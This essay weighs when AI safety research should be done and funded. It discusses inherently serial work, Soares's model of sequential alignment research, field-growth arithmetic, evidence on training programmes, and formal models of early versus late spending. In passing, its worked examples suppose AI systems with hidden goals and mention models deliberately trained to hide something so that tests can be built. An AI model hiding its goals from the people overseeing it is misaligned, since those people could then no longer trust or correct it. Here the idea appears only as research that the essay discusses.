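Three four-year experiments take twelve years if each depends on the last, but a computer can run a million dependent steps in less than a second. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that some problems, including physical simulation and mathematical reasoning, are "inherently serial", meaning that nobody can efficiently divide their steps among processors. If they are right, a problem itself can require its steps to be done in order, however well the work is organised. But their argument is about computation and doesn't show that any research problem needs years.

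Ord thought it would be a mistake to save all research labour for the last possible year, but he couldn't tell how much earlier the work had to begin. If safety research is like his business examples, which took a couple of years at most, a funder with ten years left could put off most of the work for seven or eight years. The case for starting now depends on whether some safety research needs much longer.

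### Amdahl's law

The standard formula for this limit comes from computing. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), Gene Amdahl argued against relying on many processors working together. About 40% of the instructions computers carried out were housekeeping, such as managing data, and this work appeared to be sequential. He thought designers of a specialised machine might halve that share but almost certainly couldn't cut it by two-thirds. Even if the rest took no time, the whole job would go only five to seven times faster.

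Amdahl made the argument in words. Later writers put it as a formula, and UMSL's *Moore's Law*, a page of teaching notes, states it for any task. If s is the share of the work that is sequential and N is the number of workers, then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of the work is sequential, ten workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one. A hundred finish 9.2 times as fast, and no number of workers can finish more than ten times as fast.

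For research with a deadline, the length of the sequential part matters more than its share of the total work. Suppose a project would take one researcher 20 years, including two years of work that must be done in sequence. Ten researchers could finish it in 3.8 years and a hundred in 2.2, so it can safely start late. A project of 200 researcher-years with the same sequential share would take at least 20 years, however many people worked on it.

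The formula applies to a job of fixed size. Computer engineers later objected that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems, in which the sequential part is a smaller share of the work. Similarly, a thousand researchers can study far more questions in five years than ten can. That helps if many modest findings can replace one deep result. If only the deep result will do, a larger field won't reach it any sooner.

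### Adding people to a late project

Ord referred his readers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's 1975 book on managing software projects. Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, observed that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues who would otherwise be working on it, and somebody has to divide up the tasks again. Communication also takes more time, because the number of pairs of people who may need to talk grows faster than the team, from 10 pairs among five people to 45 among ten.

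Suppose five programmers have three months of work left, or 15 person-months, and five more people join. For the first two months, each newcomer produces nothing and takes up half of one colleague's time, so the team completes 5 person-months of work instead of 10. If meetings then take a fifth of everyone's time, the ten programmers need another 1.25 months to do the remaining 10 person-months, and the project finishes about a week later than it would have without the newcomers. If a year of work had remained when they joined, the project would have finished about three months earlier than without them.

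Brooks's observation is therefore a reason to recruit before the final rush. It isn't evidence that research takes decades, because the delays he described come from learning and coordination and last for months. That fits the short time scales in Ord's business examples.

### What economists know about crowded research

In growth models developed by the economist Charles Jones, the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power, λ. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, for instance because some duplicate one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 3/4 for technology as a whole.

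The table compares the speed-up that this value implies with Amdahl's law when a tenth of the work is sequential.

| Workers | Amdahl's law, one-tenth sequential | λ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 178 |

The two formulas give almost the same result with ten workers but differ by a factor of 18 with a thousand, because Amdahl's law sets an upper limit on the speedup and the economists' formula doesn't. Data from a field that has grown tenfold may therefore be little help in predicting whether a much larger field would reach a limit.

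Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that, at any given time, there must be a ceiling on how fast progress can go, however many people work on it. He imagines engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools can raise the ceiling. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once.

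Trammell also thinks that a shortage of people and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up the work. If so, slow progress in a small field is more likely due to a shortage of researchers than to problems that must be solved in order. He adds that economists have barely studied the limits on dividing up work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also credits him with the point that a growing workforce may do the easily divided tasks first, leaving work that is harder to share.

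Crowding makes late research take more labour, even without a ceiling. If λ is 3/4, doing ten years of work in one year takes about 22 times as many researchers, or about 2.2 times as much labour in total. Ord mentioned this as a reason to start some research sooner. But on his one-tenth figure for early object-level research, an hour of late work would still be worth more than four early hours after allowing for the extra labour.

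Ideas can also become harder to find as a field advances. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), researchers in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed substantially more labour to sustain the same rate of progress, because they have used up the easier ideas. Each advance therefore takes more work, but a larger group may still be able to share it.

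Training is a clearer case, since people have to learn a field before they can extend it. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005), Benjamin Jones modelled how newcomers respond as knowledge accumulates and each generation has more to learn. They can study for longer, or specialise more narrowly and work in teams. He tested six predictions of the model on data about individual inventors and found evidence consistent with all of them.

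The average age at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors made their noted innovations rose by six years over the twentieth century, according to a study by Jones reported on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Age and Great Invention*, 2011). A later version of the study, *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008), closely links the low output of young innovators to the age at which people finish their doctorates. Innovators did not make up for starting late by producing more after middle age.

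If reaching the frontier of a subject takes six years, people who begin five years before the deadline won't be able to extend that frontier in time. But Jones studied exceptional people in mostly old fields. AI safety is young, so its newcomers may have less to learn. His results support allowing some years for training, but they don't show that the research afterward must take decades.

### Soares's toy model

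The best-known argument that alignment needs decades of sequential work comes from Nate Soares, who made it in 2022 while head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was replying to researchers who admitted that their work made AI more capable but defended it by saying it advanced alignment even more. Soares thought this reasoning ignored the order in which alignment research has to happen.

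In his toy model, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, takes 1,000 person-years of research:

- 900 person-years divide into pieces of five years each, which 180 people could complete at the same time.
- 100 person-years form four pieces, each of which takes 25 consecutive years.

Suppose AGI is 26 years away. Four people who begin now will finish the long pieces with a year to spare. If somebody's research brings AGI forward by two years, the four will finish a year too late. Even if the same research completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work, alignment would still not be solved in time, because it needs the long pieces too.

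The four long pieces of research take 25 years each and run in parallel, so all four can be finished in 25 years. If each had to wait for the one before, they would take 100 years. AGI in 26 years would then arrive long before the research was finished, and losing two more years would not change whether it was finished in time.

In the model, delay does much more harm to the long pieces than to the divisible work. If nobody starts on the long pieces for two years, the result is as bad as if AGI had come two years sooner. The 180 people doing the divisible work could wait 21 years and still finish on time.

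Soares thinks the stages are long because of how theoretical fields develop. A field first forms around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation then learns those concepts well enough to see the remaining problems, while still young enough to find a different approach. He saw this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics, among other subjects. If alignment needs three such changes, he doubted that a field could make them in five years, however many talented people joined once the danger was obvious, and even 25 years seemed fast to him.

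He also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that research is easier to divide among people the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave, because many people can make observations at once. It is more sequential when it depends on finding the right concepts or building a theory. He placed much current alignment research somewhere between the two.

### How well does the model hold up?

The conclusion depends on the assumption that each long piece of work takes 25 years. If each took ten, bringing AGI forward from 26 years to 24 would do no harm, and the work could begin more than a decade from now. Soares's best examples of individual work don't support the 25-year figure. He mentions Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, and imagines a researcher withdrawing for a handful of years to rethink the subject. Only his claim that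 new generations must replace old ones would make the work take decades, and he bases that claim on his reading of history, without systematic data.

One reader objected that all his examples came from mathematics and theory, which may be unusually sequential. The reader argued that engineering is easier to divide among many people, citing the rapid technological progress of wartime. A defender replied that the examples came from theory for a reason, since researchers don't yet know how to align a powerful AI system even in principle. Once somebody works that out, many engineers can help build and improve the solution.

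The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that safety must wait for such a theory. Another reader thought practical methods might be good enough if AI improves slowly and each generation of systems helps align the next. AI systems that do research might also shorten the sequential work itself, but that question belongs with the case for leaving research to them.

Another objection is that people may need the divisible research to find out which sequential research matters. Suppose each of the four long pieces has a 50% chance of being the right one to work on, and alignment needs all four. A field that chose now would have about a 6% chance of getting them all right. If five years of experiments raised the chance for each piece to 90%, that would rise to about 66%. Doing the experiments first and then the long pieces would take 30 years, so this plan is much better if AGI is 35 years away but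 would finish too late if it is 26 years away. The objection therefore weakens the case for starting long theoretical work at once when timelines are long, but when they are short, the field may have to choose without the experiments.

Empirical research can also require a long series of steps done in order. A commenter interested in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, pointed out that somebody must work out how to interpret a new type of network before many people can apply the method. Whether research is empirical or theoretical is therefore only a rough guide to whether it can be divided among many people.

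The two years in the example are also open to question. Another reader asked whether building AGI has sequential stages of its own. If it does, a researcher who does only the divisible part of that work may hardly speed up AGI's arrival. This would weaken Soares's criticism of capabilities research, but not his reason for starting sequential safety research early.

*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* responds to Soares by asking for ways to divide even the deep theoretical work. Even if extra people don't speed up the work, they may make success more likely. Suppose the work has four long pieces, and one team has a 50% chance of completing each. With one team per piece, the chance of completing all four is about 6%. With three independent teams per piece, it rises to about 59%, though the work still takes 25 years. This works only if the teams think differently. Trammell suggests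 that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

Together, these objections undermine the numbers in Soares's argument but not its structure. He gives some reason to think that developing new theory takes several years, but much weaker reasons to think that it takes 25.

### Sequential work and laborious work

A large project doesn't always have to be done in sequence. Suppose researchers want to test an AI system for 2,000 kinds of bad behaviour, and each test takes one person a month. That is about 167 years of labour, but 500 trained people could do it in four months. Even if crowding and coordination doubled the labour, they would finish in eight months.

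Suppose three people want to develop a test for hidden goals. They spend two years defining what a hidden goal is, two years building a test based on that definition, and four years following systems in use to see whether the test predicts how they behave. This takes 24 person-years, about a seventh of the labour in the larger project, but they must begin at least eight years before anyone needs the result.

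A funder can pay for the 2,000 tests late, provided that enough trained people exist by then, but no budget can fit the eight-year project into the final year. Recruiting and training people for the tests may itself need an early start.

This difference helps us weigh the risk of starting a long project too late against the risk of working on the wrong problem, a comparison Ord left open. The 2,000 tests could be run later by people who know more, so his argument for waiting applies in full. Waiting improves the eight-year project only until eight years remain, because after that nobody can finish it in time. Starting early with a one-in-ten chance of being useful is therefore better than starting too late to be useful at all, though the money might still do more good on another project.

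### How can a funder tell them apart?

Researchers often describe both kinds of work as long-term, so a funder needs to ask how a project is structured as well as how long it will take. The questions in the table help distinguish the two kinds.

| Question for the researchers | Typical answer if the work is sequential | Typical answer if it is laborious |
|---|---|---|
| What would you do with three times the staff? | Try more approaches, but finish at about the same time | Finish in about half the time |
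| Why can't the later stages begin now? | Their design depends on an earlier result | They could, but nobody is free to do them |
| Could someone start from a guess at that result? | A wrong guess would make the later work useless | Yes, with small corrections afterwards |
| Why does each stage take so long? | An experiment has to run its course, or a person has to master something difficult | There are many cases to get through |

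A guess or a substitute sometimes lets researchers start a later step before finishing the one it depends on. If the team testing for hidden goals can practise on models deliberately trained to hide something, it can build much of the test before agreeing on a final definition. The project may then take six years instead of eight.

A field's past results can also suggest whether its research had to be done in sequence. People probably had to find improvements in order if later ones work only on top of earlier ones, but could probably have found them at the same time if each works on its own. Trammell proposes testing this directly by having larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, and looking for the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. The result would be less informative about research whose main difficulty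 is defining the problem.

Researchers who want immediate funding have a reason to call their work sequential. A funder can ask them what the first stage is, how long it will take and what result would let the next stage begin, and then pay for only the first stage. Starting is often cheap, as in Soares's model, where the long sequential pieces of work occupy four people at a time, compared with 180 for work that can be divided.

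These questions are unfair to the most conceptual research, because people who are still looking for the right concepts can rarely say what the second stage will be. A funder could instead support a few such people for several years and check occasionally whether their research questions are changing because of what they have learned. If the questions are the same after three years and the researchers ask only for more staff, the project is probably laborious rather than sequential, and much of it can wait.

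## How does present work increase the research done later?

Laborious research can wait only if enough trained people, money and tools will exist when it starts. Growth work produces them, so it has to start earlier than the research it supports. Ord thought an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred extra hours of labour later. The gain in research depends on how growth continues after the initial effort and how many newcomers end up doing research.

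### What growth work produces

Recruiting, mostly through university groups, conferences, books and videos, brings people into AI safety who would otherwise have done something else. The time recruits take to start doing useful work varies widely. Marius Hobbhahn came across *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), he began safety research in 2022 and then founded Apollo Research, a safety organisation. A commenter on that essay said they had often seen people do useful work within a year of getting involved. Books need little upkeep, though most reach few readers. Student groups need new organisers whenever the old ones graduate.

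Training turns recruits into researchers. For a 12-week research fellowship in summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and a research manager. Each new group of fellows requires more work, mostly from mentors. MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants that summer for roughly 120 places, with around 100 mentors. If even a quarter of the applicants were suitable, a shortage of recruits didn't limit the programme's size.

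New organisations give trained people somewhere to work. Hobbhahn developed a research plan for Apollo and found his first colleagues while at MATS in early 2023, and philanthropists provided the starting money. A MATS alumni survey includes the claim that Apollo would not exist without the programme. An organisation can start within months, but it needs managers and money for salaries every year afterwards. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed in 2024 after 19 years.

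Shared tools and datasets save later researchers from building their own. Suppose a software library for inspecting neural networks takes two person-years to write and a quarter of a person's time to maintain. If it saves each of 100 users two weeks a year, it saves about 4 researcher-years annually. If the number of users grows by 20% a year, the library saves about 104 researcher-years over a decade. If a new kind of network makes it useless after three years, it saves about 15. Ord considers general-purpose resources such as money and influence especially likely to remain useful when future needs are hard to foresee. Specialised tools are more likely to become obsolete.

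Credibility attracts established researchers who would not join a student group. In *How valuable is movement growth?*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) thought a lack of credible direct work was holding back attention to existential risk. He advised choosing work that showed people could help, even if other work would do more directly in the short term. Academic respect takes years to earn because researchers have to publish results and persuade others to build on them. It lasts only while good results keep coming. A reader of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cited a finding that the yearly output of alignment preprints and posts on a specialist forum rose from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022. The forum posts grew much faster than the preprints, so the rise is weak evidence of mainstream acceptance.

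Invested money needs the least attention while it grows, but it grows slowly. Ord expected a return of a few per cent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. At 3%, money grows by only 34% in ten years. Funders also have to spend it well, and Forethought doubts that they could use most of their money effectively if companies fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, since new projects would have too little time to start and train staff. One commenter on the capacity-building essay expected Anthropic donors to make money plentiful soon, leaving good people and projects scarce. If so, funders should spend some of their savings now on developing both.

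### Why the shape of growth matters

A field that grows 20% a year reaches 2.5 times its original size after five years and 6.2 times after ten. Suppose a recruitment drive adds ten people to such a field when it has 1,000. If the newcomers recruit others at the same rate as everyone else, and nothing limits growth, the field will always be 1% larger than it would have been. After ten years, the initial ten extra people will have grown to 62.

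Ord expected growth to slow once a movement had reached the people who were easiest to find or most interested. To see the effect, suppose the same field can never exceed 10,000 people, and growth slows steadily as it fills up:

size after t years = 10,000 / (1 + 9 × 1.2^(−t))

The table shows how many extra people the drive leads to in each case.

| Years after the drive | Extra people, no ceiling | Extra people, ceiling of 10,000 |
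|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (1%) | 10 (1%) |
| 10 | 62 (1%) | 27 (0.7%) |
| 20 | 383 (1%) | 17 (0.2%) |
| 30 | 2,374 (1%) | 4 (0.04%) |

With the ceiling, the field reaches each later size about three weeks sooner, but its final size doesn't change. In Cotton-Barratt's growth model, the value of such a speed-up is the extra work people do in the meantime. Here that is about 546 person-years, most of it while the field is still growing quickly. The early boost is valuable if AI arrives during those years, but it adds almost no researchers if AI arrives long after the field has reached its ceiling.

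Raising the limit on the field's size has the opposite pattern, with a benefit that grows over time. If better mentoring or a better reputation raises that limit from 10,000 people to 10,100, the field has only 14 more people after ten years than it otherwise would, but 64 more after twenty and 92 more after thirty. A funder who expects AI within a decade should usually prefer the recruitment drive if the two cost the same.

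In a third case, newcomers arrive because of news about AI, and existing members don't affect how many come. If 200 join every year, recruiting the ten extra people is still useful, but the benefit doesn't compound. After ten years the field still has only ten more people than it would have had, and they make up about 0.3% of it, down from 1% at first.

### How fast has the field grown?

Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Many safety researchers came from this movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible. Over ten years, a community grows 2.6-fold at 10% a year and 9.3-fold at 25%. Forethought suggests including the risk of failure in the growth rate. For example, 20% growth with a 5% chance of collapse each year averages 14%. Outcomes vary widely around this average, since the field either keeps growing at 20% or disappears.

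*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the number of full-time staff at each AI safety organisation. The totals are about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, compared with 300 and 100 in the same author's 2022 estimate. Since 2010, the number of technical staff has grown by about 21% a year and the number of technical organisations by 24%, to 68 active ones. The latest edition lists 45 non-technical organisations. An earlier edition gave about 30% annual growth for non-technical staff and organisations, but it fitted a straight line to the data, which implies a percentage growth rate that falls each year.

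These counts are rough. Readers pointed out that they omit Chinese groups and many academics, and include people at broad institutes who mostly study other subjects. Some of the rise since 2022 may come from a more thorough search. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimates that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

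The rate of progress would also grow less than these headcounts. Under the economists' formula for crowded research, with λ at 3/4, a field 6.2 times larger would advance only about 3.9 times as fast.

### Do training programmes add researchers?

MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active safety start-ups. But when MATS followed up with one group from 2024, it found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months, while 17% had no job. A third were doing independent research, and only 6% were at technical safety organisations. The results are compatible, since many people need more than five months to find a position.

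MATS also received 123 responses to an alumni survey in 2025. Alumni chose whether to answer, which MATS thinks skewed the sample heavily towards the engaged and successful. The results are also hard to interpret, because the share working at a safety organisation is 83–100% in the figures for each cohort but 50–80% or more in the accompanying summary. Some of the cohort figures cover as few as four people. MATS treats the survey as evidence of the most the programme could have achieved.

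None of this shows how many alumni would have become safety researchers without MATS. The programme accepts about one applicant in eighteen, so the people it selects would probably have done well anyway. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni named greater skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Greater skill increases the research a field can do, but a better résumé or reference may only help someone get a job over an equally good candidate.

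MATS could learn more by following the people who narrowly missed a place. Each mentor ranks applicants, so the last to receive offers should be fairly similar to the first on the waiting list. If both groups were equally likely to be doing safety research three years later, the programme would have changed little for people near the cut-off.

### Coefficient Giving's case for building capacity

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that many new hires at large safety organisations would do more good by founding groups that recruit and train people, or by joining such groups early. It was written by a member of the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The team gave away over $150 million in 2025, and its 11 staff make up a third of the organisation's capacity for AI grantmaking.

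The basic argument is that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life almost doubles their own lifetime contribution. This only works if people can reliably change others' careers, so the team surveyed 329 people in 2023 who were doing, or seemed likely to do, important work on catastrophic risks. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation the team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (20%).

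The essay acknowledges that the sample came partly from organisations doing capacity-building, that respondents knew who was asking, and that the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022. Another problem is that an influence can be important without adding a researcher. Catherine Brewer, who now works at Coefficient, thought friends at Oxford had sped things up for her by perhaps six months. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind came close to accepting a job in finance before choosing a year of safety internships. If AI is ten years away, someone who would not otherwise have entered the field contributes ten researcher-years, while a six-month speed-up contributes half a year. The multiplier is therefore twenty times larger if most recruits would otherwise have gone into finance for good than if most were sped up by six months.

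If the field grows by 20% from the 1,100 people in the 2025 count, it gains 220 people. If the team's $150 million caused all of that growth, each extra person would cost roughly $680,000. That could be reasonable for someone who stays ten years, but it is hard to justify for six months. The true cost could be lower, because the count misses people and some of the money improves the work of those already in the field. It could also be much higher, because many people would have joined without these grants.

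The author has an interest in the conclusion. The author's team at Coefficient funds many of the programmes the essay praises and ran the survey, and two of the four people quoted in support also work there. This is a reason to discount the essay's confidence, but the author's career is some evidence of sincerity. The author once split time between technical and capacity-building grants, then moved fully to capacity building after judging it several times more valuable. The author says technical opportunities have improved since then, and admits to having no rigorous way to compare the two.

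Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, thought people capable of founding such groups should strongly consider it, but he didn't know how many of the new hires were capable. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt wanted researchers to spend more of their time on capacity-building while continuing their research. Greenblatt's version would take less time away from research than the author's proposal, since someone who mentors for a few hours a week can still spend most of their time on research.

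Commenters raised three objections that no survey of successful recruits can settle. One argued that capacity-building has probably done great net harm if it deserves credit for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Others replied that anyone who counts such distant effects must also count the public understanding of AI risk that the same community created. A second commenter worried that training leads people into making AI more capable. A reply cited MATS figures that put 1.4% of alumni in capabilities work and 49% in alignment or control. A third asked about the good that recruits would have done elsewhere, such as in public health, which the multiplier argument leaves out.

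### The risks of growing quickly

Ord warned that rapid growth can dilute a movement with people who understand its work poorly, change its core values, or make it more likely to collapse.

Faster growth dilutes a field's experience more. If nobody leaves, a field that grows by 20% a year has five experienced members for each person in their first year, while a field that doubles every year has only one. After five years, people who joined during that time make up 60% of the slower field and 97% of the faster one, so the faster field's founders have little chance to pass on what they know. EA Forum's *Value of movement growth* describes how values can drift under these conditions, as many people with particular interests join and slowly shift the movement towards those interests.

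Recruiting for numbers can also drive away the people a field most needs. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* argues that this happened in student groups, where efforts to attract many newcomers undermined careful thinking. In 2017, Cotton-Barratt regretted that his earlier article had left out the effort that coordination takes. He thought a community might do best to include most of the people well placed to contribute and few others, which for some problems would mean staying small.

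Research growth that depends on one donor can end within days, for reasons unrelated to the research. Seven people in Coefficient's survey named a charitable arm of FTX among their main influences. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. Today's programmes rely heavily on a few funders.

### How much object-level work is enough?

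A field could also grow indefinitely without solving anything. *EA risks falling into a meta trap but we can avoid it* describes a hypothetical case in which student chapters exist mainly to set up more chapters. Each recruit would look like a success because they bring in others.

For one person, recruiting others is better than doing research only if a large enough share of the recruits do object-level work. If the recruits are as good at research as the recruiter, that share must be more than a tenth for ten recruits and more than a third for three.

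Two hypothetical plans for a whole field both start with 1,000 people and last ten years. In the first, a fifth of the field does growth work, and the field grows by 20% a year and produces about 20,800 researcher-years of object-level work. In the second, four-fifths do growth work and the field grows by 30% a year. It ends up more than twice as large as in the first plan but produces only about 8,500 researcher-years of object-level work, less than the 10,000 that the original 1,000 people would have produced by doing nothing else. To match the first plan's output while still growing by 30% a year, the field would have to keep about half its people on object-level work.

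Half is therefore a reasonable minimum share for direct work over the whole period, although the figure depends on the growth rates assumed. The share should rise towards the end, when new recruits have little time left to contribute. It shouldn't start near zero, though, since Cotton-Barratt argues that too little direct work slows a movement's growth by inviting criticism and making it harder to explain what the movement is for.

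AI safety doesn't appear to be near this limit. Of the 645 people on the technical list in the 2025 count, 48 worked at MATS, Constellation or the London Initiative for AI Safety, which mainly train researchers or give them a place to work. The list omits other recruiting and training organisations, including 80,000 Hours. If those employed another 200 people, only about a fifth of the field would be doing growth work.

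## How do formal models weigh early against late work?

Whether a field should recruit, start solving problems now or save its money depends on several unknown quantities. Formal models show how these quantities combine. Ord asked for quantitative work of this kind in 2014, and Cotton-Barratt (2015) offered two simple models in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. They compare safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years, which has to happen early, with work for AI that arrives in 20 to 70 years, which can begin now or wait.

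### Why returns might be logarithmic

In both models, the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the total work on it. This reflects uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Suppose the solution could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and the work needed is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges. Then 100 researcher-years give a 25% chance of success, and 1,000 give 50%. As with the logarithmic formula for total value, one more unit of work adds b/x to the chance of success, where x is the total work and b is a constant.

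The logarithmic assumption fails when part of a problem's difficulty is known. An essay from the Global Priorities Project considers a task that combines a problem of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work. Nobody can finish the task with 500 units, so adding one more at that point gains nothing unless others later supply the rest. Much of the laborious testing that safety requires may be like this. Cotton-Barratt warned that his models depended quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption.

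### The direct-value model

Let S be the problem of making AI safe if it arrives soon, and L the same problem if it arrives later. The comparison takes three steps:

1. An extra unit of work on a problem is worth the probability p of facing that problem, multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves it.
2. With logarithmic returns, that chance is proportional to n/r. Here r is all the relevant work people will have done by the time they need a solution, and n is how useful present work is compared with work done just before AI arrives. The factor n allows for nearsightedness.
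3. Dividing the value for S by the value for L cancels the constant b, if people are about equally unsure how hard the two problems are.

The result is a product of three ratios:

value of S work / value of L work = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

The constant matters little even if it doesn't cancel exactly. If one problem's difficulty could span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, the answer would change by a factor of two.

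Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, for estimates. The last row of the table comes from his other model.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, p(S)/p(L) | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by arrival, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

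With the medians, the ratio is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. These researchers thought early arrival was much less likely than late arrival, but an extra unit of work aimed at early arrival was still worth about three times as much as one aimed at late arrival, mainly because far fewer people would have time to contribute.

### The growth model

The direct-value model assumes that present work has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt thought this was wrong, so he also modelled the opposite extreme, in which all growth comes from work already done.

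Suppose people have done h units of work on a problem, and the total grows at rate g for the t years until AI arrives. The final total is h × e^(gt), and its logarithm is ln(h) + gt. An extra unit today therefore raises the chance of success by b/h, whatever the arrival date. Early arrival leaves less time for growth, but each unit of work then counts for more, and the two effects cancel. This leaves two ratios:

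value of S work / value of L work = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

The medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is worth about one and a half times as much.

Cotton-Barratt chose models that err in opposite directions. The direct-value model leaves out growth, which helps most with problems decades away. The growth model assumes that exponential growth continues until AI arrives, which exaggerates the benefit to those problems. He expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work have broadly similar value, so an unusually good opportunity in either is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also thought the models gave weak support for more work on early arrival.

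Support for that last conclusion is weak partly because the estimates vary so much. Combining the lowest estimates and then the highest gives a range of 0.12 to 153 in the direct-value model and 0.17 to 17 in the growth model. Perhaps nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the advice. All the estimates also came from a handful of colleagues at one institute, who probably shared many assumptions.

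The direct-value result also depends on how success scales with total work. If success grew with the square root of total work, the ratio for total work would contribute a factor of √10 instead of 10, and the result would drop from 3.3 to about 1.

### What if early arrival is as likely as late?

If AI were as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the 50 years after that, and the other medians stayed the same, the direct-value model would give 1 × 1.5 × 10 = 15 and the growth model would give 1 × 3 = 3. Both models would then favour work aimed at early arrival. The growth model favours such work once early arrival is more than a third as likely as late arrival.

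The other ratios would probably have changed too. If many people now work on the assumption that AI is close, the late problem may be the more neglected one. Suppose they have done three times as much work on S as on L. The growth model would then give 1 × 1/3 = 0.33, even with equal likelihoods.

The direct-value model also affects Ord's advice to postpone object-level research. Suppose a researcher can do a year of such work now or save it for 25 years. People will do 100 researcher-years of relevant work if AI comes soon and 1,000 if it comes later. On Ord's guess, work done now keeps a tenth of its value for late AI, and the median relevance ratio then implies that it keeps 15% for early AI. A likelihood ratio of 0.22 means an 18% chance of early arrival:

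work now: 0.18 × 0.15/100 + 0.82 × 0.10/1,000 ≈ 0.00035

work saved: 0.82 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.00082

Waiting is 2.3 times as good as working now, not ten times, because anyone who waits can't help if AI comes early. If early and late arrival are equally likely, working now is 1.6 times as good as waiting.

Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoid work on early AI arrival for a less respectable reason, which is that few want to spend twenty years on something that will probably make them look foolish. A 1% chance of early arrival may justify the work, but if AI doesn't arrive early, that chance will probably look in hindsight as if it had been close to zero.

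### How fast should a funder spend?

A funder has to choose a rate of spending as well as a target. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, imagined a single funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI safety and decides each year how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. The model follows three stocks:

- Capital grows with investment returns and new donations, and falls with spending.
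- Research includes safety knowledge, trained researchers and safe models.
- Influence includes personal connections with developers and laws that constrain them.

With the default values, where x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence in millions of dollars, R and I are the stocks, and c is the influence each dollar buys compared with earlier years, the stocks change each year by:

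change in R = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

change in I = x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 × c − 0.25 × I

The small exponents represent steep diminishing returns, so doubling the yearly research budget produces only 23% more research that year. The subtracted terms represent depreciation. Research loses 3% of its value a year, while influence loses half its value in less than three years, for instance because other companies overtake the ones the funder knows. Influence also becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

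Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and each can partly replace the other. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation does most good in the middle and little at either end. The funder maximises

sum over all years of (chance that AGI arrives that year) × (chance of success if it does) × (discount)

The discount is 2% a year, mainly for the risk that some other catastrophe makes the work useless.

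The table shows the approximate share of capital that the funder should spend each year, averaged over 2022 to 2030. Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual funders were spending at most 3% at the time.

| Difficulty of success | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Their main conclusion is therefore that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. A harder problem is a reason to spend faster for a funder who expects AI by 2030, but more slowly for one who expects it in 2050. The S-shaped curve helps explain this, since a funder on its flat lower part gains little from spending early and may do better to save until she can afford to reach the steep part.

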